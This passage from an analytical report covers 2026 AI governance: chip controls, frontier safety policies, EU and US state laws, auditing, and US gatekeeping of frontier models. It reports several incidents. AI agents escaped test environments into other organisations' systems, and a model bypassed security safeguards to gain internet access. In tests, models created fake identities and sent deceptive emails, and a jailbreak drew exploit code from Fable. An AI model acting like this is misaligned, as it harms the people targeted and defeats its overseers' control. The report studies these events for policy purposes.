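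After a model is published, governments can still regulate companies, but they can't control every copy. The Trump administration reportedly considered putting Moonshot on a list of companies that need licences to receive US technology, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The first measure might slow Moonshot's next model. The second would make existing Chinese models less convenient for American businesses to use, which is partly why companies signed the July 2026 letter against early restrictions. Neither would take Kimi K3 away from someone who had already downloaded it.

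China's draft has the same limit, because it leaves out technology that is already public. Even a worldwide ban on hosting would stop mainly casual users. It would do more against the largest models, since a government could also watch the companies that rent out the hardware to run them. But this gets harder as models of the same capability get smaller.

### A small frontier and a short delay

The evidence at the frontier is consistent with chip controls working. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blames that shortage for the gap between Chinese and American models. Computing power limits not only training but also how many experiments a company can run and how many copies of a model can work at once. China could therefore be six months behind on a test but much further behind in what it can do with AI.

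But the controls haven't kept Chinese companies out of the group just behind the leaders, and they may not explain the whole shortage. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents, according to Cheung and Wang. Some of that difference might exist without any controls, because the American companies earn more. The controls may also have reduced Chinese spending, since companies have less reason to build data centres if they can't buy the best chips.

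Restricting access to a given AI capability has delayed its spread by only months. Open models have matched the test scores of earlier closed models within four to ten months, and models that run on home computers have done so within about a year. Some dangerous capabilities may spread more slowly, since tests may miss practical skills that matter for making a weapon. Even so, a plan that relies on keeping a capability scarce for ten years looks unrealistic.

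Chip controls may have increased the number of people able to run powerful models. If Chinese developers publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves, then holding those developers back also added users whom nobody can monitor. However, ByteDance has kept its main models closed under the same controls. A Z.ai director said his company moved to open release after seeing the success of DeepSeek's R1, so commercial reasons matter too.

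To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how China's AI industry would have developed without them, and there is no similar country without the controls to compare it with. If the gap is six months today, the controls may have added five of those months or none.

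## Evidence on making AI developers more reliable

Even if restriction limits the US frontier to five to ten companies, one careless company could cause a catastrophe. These companies have made promises about safety since 2023, and some governments have turned parts of those promises into law. Both have probably changed what companies test and publish. It is harder to tell whether the promises and laws have made a catastrophe less likely, because outsiders can't see most of what happens inside the companies.

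### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a company's plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies published by December 2025.

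Most policies start with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or nuclear weapons. Companies typically test for such abilities during training and before release.

If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add specific safeguards, some to protect the weights from thieves and others to stop customers from misusing the model. The policy also needs a rule for what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Under its policy, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At a "Critical" threshold, it needs safeguards even during development.

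All twelve policies include safeguards against misuse, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Without such conditions, a company can continue developing or releasing a model regardless of its test results.

Policies have affected developers' decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, excluding some kinds of theft by insiders. Anthropic wrote the rule, tested the model and judged the result, and it could also change the rule.

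The tests are also unreliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. It cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which says evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. It also describes an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model probably can't help make a weapon if it can't answer hard biology questions, but isn't necessarily dangerous if it can. Even a low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full abilities, which just seven of the twelve policies address.

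### Fuller policies with weaker promises

Companies have made their policies more detailed since 2023. Google DeepMind's policy now covers manipulation, misalignment and the company's own use of its models, and Meta has published more about how it identifies risks.

Companies have also weakened their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic dropped its original pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy.

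Models of racing would predict this, because a developer that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do has the most to lose when they are close behind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July employee statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

A conditional promise can sustain restraint between firms that see each other's progress, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If they can't see it, each may wait for the others to pause first, so that none does.

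METR notes that xAI, unlike most companies, relies heavily on numerical test scores. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, so even a precise threshold might not affect whether xAI releases a model.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

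They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, then settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

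A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was bad. The companies hadn't promised to publish their security practices, and publishing too much could help a thief. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models. The scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got credit without making models that produce either.

The study also can't establish that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed as a result.

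The *AI Safety Index* covers more recent conduct and more countries. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents, test results and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

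Companies got much better grades for openness than for preparing for the most dangerous AI. In the Institute's summary, Anthropic has a B+ for sharing information, but no company has more than a D+ for "existential safety", and six of the nine failed it. That category covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control. Four companies' overall grades had fallen since the previous edition in December 2025 and only Meta's had risen, although a new panel or new questions can also change a grade.

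The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023. Some of its reviewers also campaign for stricter rules. This advocacy could make the grades harsher, but it doesn't obviously explain the companies' ranking, which is similar to Wang and colleagues'. The table compares results for the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026.

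| Accord signatory | Score on the 2023 commitments | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | Didn't sign in 2023 | F |

The similarity arises partly because both studies give credit for publishing information. A grade from either study can't be converted into a company's chance of causing a catastrophe (p in the basic formula). An outsider can read a safety policy, but usually can't see how a company uses its computing power, what its staff reported internally, which test results it left out or how it uses a model before release.

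### Binding rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has the broadest duties and the largest fines. It treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so they should know in advance what the next warning sign would be.

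California's law, Senate Bill 53, makes large developers write, publish and follow a safety policy. They must also report serious incidents and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes building a national framework on state laws like these.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
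| Training threshold, in computing operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |

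The two state laws impose their main duties only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a small firm that trained a dangerous model would be exempt from most of the rules.

The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe the EU €900 million. A $1 million fine in California is 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million training run, so it is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain an important lead. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale.

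The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI, published or updated fuller policies as US and EU deadlines approached, which suggests but doesn't prove that these laws helped. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last in the Index, but the reviewers only had evidence from up to two months before the EU could impose fines.

A weakness of California's approach is that each company decides what goes into the policy it must follow. Once a regulator can punish broken promises, a company has a reason to promise less, and it could comply with the law under a policy that never requires it to pause. This may not be why companies weakened their pause pledges, since some cited competitors instead, but the law didn't prevent them from doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites such backsliding to argue that the government should set the standards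 itself.

### New voluntary promises in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

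At first the accord had no official deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set dates for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadline for safety teams and auditors is 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

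The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, as Wang and colleagues recommended, by setting more specific goals and covering a smaller group of companies with more in common. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are ready, so they could choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. It also isn't clear how much the public will learn from the audits, and a company that misses a deadline has broken no law.

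France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a separate agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

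The Paris Call includes more governments than the accord, but the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The phrase "where appropriate" could also let a company refuse testing when it would be most useful. Shared alerts may be more valuable, because a company that learns how a rival's safeguards failed can check its own for the same flaw.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Neither agreement limits the speed of AI development, but one signatory, Anthropic, has slowed part of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

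Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic to delay pretraining its next frontier model, and that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment first. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This risks losing ground to its US rivals, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind.

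The six-week delay seems to slow capabilities very little. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can keep improving its methods and apply them when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

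However, Anthropic's stated purpose was to make the next model safer, and the estimate doesn't measure that. If more than 100 people spend the time fixing security holes, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. They could also achieve little, in which case the company has given up a lot for almost nothing. Outsiders can't yet tell which is closer to the truth.

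Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout AI's takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, but it is still small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. They used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

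Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Critics consider even that inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, then negotiations with China over an international slowdown.

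*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after a model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Both that delay and Anthropic's are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time for safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after an earlier slowdown that such "ad hoc decisions" aren't enough, and that development across the whole frontier needs to be paced in a way others can predict and verify.

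### Agents that left their test environments

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These are two of the three best-rated companies in the *AI Safety Index*, so a good grade for safety practices doesn't guarantee that a company can contain its models.

The disclosures also don't prove that other companies are safer. A company with poor monitoring may never notice that an agent has escaped, and one that notices may not tell anyone. A count of reported incidents partly measures how honestly and carefully people report them, as with the accidents in pathogen laboratories.

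The EU's response will show how far its new powers extend. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's largest fines won't apply to some of the riskiest work, which companies do before they sell a model.

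### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate its agents' break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. This was an unusual degree of outside scrutiny. But in October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one of the firings involved contact with METR.

Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

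Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the materials he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests. All three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made other staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

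OpenAI hasn't publicly explained exactly what the researchers did wrong, so outsiders can't judge whose account is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, and a leaked security detail could help a thief. But the dispute can harm oversight even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

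California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers who can investigate them, but it doesn't clearly protect employees who talk to a private evaluator. An agreement between a company and its auditor could address this by stating what employees may disclose and letting them speak to the auditor without a manager present.

### What an auditor would need to see

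An auditor can't establish that a company is reliable by testing its latest model. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an auditor would need records of which research used the new model and when. Checking whether thieves could steal the weights would mean seeing who has access and trying to break in. To learn whether managers ignored a warning, the auditor would need internal messages and private interviews with staff.

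*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to all these kinds of information, including training processes, computing power use and management decisions. It recommends that they examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. It also recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change, since a new version of a model can make an audit out of date within days.

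Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither the third level nor the fourth was technically or organisationally possible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

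Unless auditing methods have improved very quickly, the auditors hired under the White House accord won't be able to rule out that a company is deceiving them. They could still find many ordinary failures, such as missing access controls or skipped tests. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or promote AI auditing, so they stand to gain from more of it, but they are frank about its current limits.

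### Few companies to inspect and few to punish

At twenty experts per company, keeping permanent inspectors at ten companies might take only 200 experts, while a thousand companies would need 20,000. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland also supports this, though he disagrees with Amodei about whether to pause.

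But an auditor with few possible clients has more reason to please each one. An auditor paid equally by six companies would lose about 17% of its income if one left, while an accounting firm with 600 equal clients would lose less than 0.2%. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before taking jobs at companies they audited. They also propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports going further and having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor.

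A leading AI company could be as hard to punish as Boeing. If the EU blocked its models, businesses that had built products on them might have to rewrite their software, and other suppliers might not have enough chips to serve everyone. A large fine would avoid this disruption, but the company may treat it as a cost of staying ahead.

Courts can also put some pressure on AI developers. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough. The worst catastrophes would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make a company take the full damage into account.

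Competition for staff can also push companies toward responsible practices. Amodei says he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. This pressure also depends on candidates having several good employers to choose from, so merging the frontier companies into one project would remove it along with the race.

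## The 2026 US experiment in gatekeeping frontier models

A developer that sells access to a closed model normally decides who can use it. In 2026 the US government began to influence that decision for the most capable models. This combined the two strategies, because the developer or the government chose a few trusted users to get a new model first.

### From a private preview to the June order

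In April, Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software security flaws to release more widely. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing.

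President Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office, but Mythos later changed minds in Washington. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes officials who now wanted to see powerful models before their public release. In late May, Trump cancelled a draft order because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

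Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days. The government would measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model passed a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) could declare it a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

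The order also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, pushed for this clause, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. He also secured the 30-day limit and kept the process voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. Just Security points out that the order also doesn't define a trusted partner or specify how long the partners' early access lasts and when everyone else can use the model.

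### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

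Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration.

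If Anthropic is right, the order took away an ability people could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the technique Amazon reported. Officials could still have worried that a better jailbreak would unlock the underlying model's much greater hacking ability. But Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

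The controls ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos remained restricted, as Anthropic had intended from the start, and the company kept negotiating with the government over which other partners could have it.

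Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. The episode made at least one safeguard stricter, although it is unclear how much danger that removed.

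Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The proposed scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for a repair instead of shutting off the models.

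### OpenAI's preview and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

About 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI sent the government names and got feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* accepts the arrangement as a temporary step but objects to making it the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems,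 among others.

After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model.

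Later that month, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that developers would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. Officials again described participation as voluntary.

The administration finished the framework by early August and showed it to leading AI companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access.

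The limit on employees could matter more than the limit on customers, because companies use new models to help build the next ones. A strict 30-day wait might delay superintelligence by between 37 and 126 days, going by Gould and Bostock's estimates for shorter and longer waits. But officials reportedly asked to receive models close to their public release, and by then a company may have used the model internally for months.

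### Who counted as trusted

The government has not published a list of trusted partners or its criteria for choosing them. Anthropic said that the first users of the restored Mythos 5 were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these users were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as confusing to outsiders.

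Keeping the group small makes vetting much easier. Suppose each of 20 partners has a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing a model or letting someone steal it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.2%. With 100 million customers, each one's chance would have to be about one in 50 billion to keep the total that low. However, a partner such as Microsoft has many employees, so vetting the company is not the same as vetting everyone who might use the model.

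Also, the partners may not be the defenders who most need help. The June order directed officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get advanced security tools, including covered models. The companies known to have had access to Mythos are mostly large technology companies. They can protect small organisations by fixing widely used software, but only if those organisations install the fixes.

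A model can also misbehave when its user is trustworthy. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 with internet access and with some safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, and Mythos was responsible for 17 of them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The institute is about as trustworthy a user as a government could choose, so choosing users carefully does little to reduce this risk.

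### A voluntary process or a licence without a law

The administration argues that hostile actors could use these models for cyberattacks, and that a short delay lets the government test safeguards and gives defenders a head start. Publishing the benchmark could also help developers train models to pass it without making them safer.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model. But in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it objects that the president now decides, without a law from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A president could secretly give one political party early access before an election, or hold back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. These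 examples are hypothetical, but the public would have no way to find out if either happened.

The export controls were consistent with the wording of the June order, although the Center says they contradicted the order. The clause against licensing limits only its own section of the order, and the Commerce Department used separate powers. But the controls showed other developers what could follow if they refused a voluntary request. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

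Some conservatives and former Trump officials share these concerns. Dean Ball, who once advised the administration and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, calls the system an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Sacks doesn't explain in these reports why he wanted the clause against licensing, but he seems to have foreseen that a voluntary review could become compulsory. His clause didn't prevent that, because the government had other ways to apply pressure.

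Developers have reasons to take part even without threats. The law firm Skadden warns in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those who don't may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves.

Smaller developers complain that only the largest companies have seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish them. Leaving open models out of the framework spares their developers a review, but Nolan found that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Both effects are plausible, so the exclusion could help or hurt open-model developers.

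The framework leaves out open models, which is a large security gap. For example, it would do nothing about Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, which turned security fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's test. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials were treating Chinese models as a separate problem.

The government may also lack the staff to make these decisions well. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said the administration had dismissed the risks for too long to hire the necessary experts, and called its approvals "vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful, arguing that a future mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous. Such a benchmark would help with hacking, but no comparable test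 yet exists for whether a model will stay under control.

### The gatekeeper's dispute with Anthropic

A gatekeeper can also be unreliable, and its mistakes affect every company it oversees. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous killing. After contract talks broke down, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Within about two months, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that decision and use Anthropic's new models.

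The courts have disagreed about the government's motives and powers. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

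None of this proves that the controls on Fable were retaliation. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have imposed similar ones, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but the cases differed because Fable was already public and had a reported jailbreak. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the controls were meant to protect security or punish Anthropic.

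The gatekeeper would also gain power. Davidson and colleagues warned that leaders could use exclusive access to advanced AI to seize power, and the framework offers the government up to 30 days with each covered model before other partners get it. The June order requires limits on how officials use the models. But if those limits are in the secret framework, courts, journalists and most members of Congress can't check whether they are strong enough.

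*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that companies negotiating alone have little power to resist government pressure. The paper calls this capture, a term that usually refers to companies influencing their regulator, though here the government would be influencing the companies. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown could have put off investors. Common published standards would let companies resist an improper request together.

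### What the restrictions changed

The delays are the easiest effect to measure.

| Model | Restricted period | Who could use it | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June | No customers | 14 days |
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | No customers | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | About 20 companies at first | 13 days |

These delays are short compared with the lag between closed and open models at hacking, which a British estimate puts at four to seven months. They could also postpone distillation, since a rival can't copy the outputs of a model it can't use, but only by a similar number of days. Anthropic's own decision in April gave defenders much more time, about two months between the first limited release of Mythos and the launch of Fable.

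It is harder to tell what defenders did with that time. Anthropic says the models in Project Glasswing helped them secure critically important software. Even a count of the flaws they fixed wouldn't show that restricting access was better than releasing the model to everyone. Researchers would also need to know how many flaws defenders would have fixed with open access, and how many flaws attackers would have exploited before defenders fixed them, which nobody can observe directly.

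The restrictions could also have pushed customers towards models that no government can switch off. RUSI expects the restrictions to encourage other countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Its examples of national AI projects that already use or build such models are weak evidence that the controls had this effect. Chile's president, for instance, announced Latam-GPT in February, before the June controls. Better evidence would be a clear shift in spending or usage after 12 June among foreign customers who had relied on Anthropic, compared with similar customers who hadn't.

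### Replacing the framework with a law

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know about it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, so the two sources aren't independent. The September White House accord covers companies' internal controls and audits but doesn't settle who may use a new model.

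Anthropic and the Center both want Congress to let the government block or restrict dangerous models under clear rules. The Center's version would make restrictions temporary, require the government to disclose them, and allow courts and possibly Congress to overturn them. Under such a law, Anthropic could have demanded reasons for the June order. A court might have taken more than 19 days to rule, but officials who expect to defend a decision in court have more reason to make it carefully.

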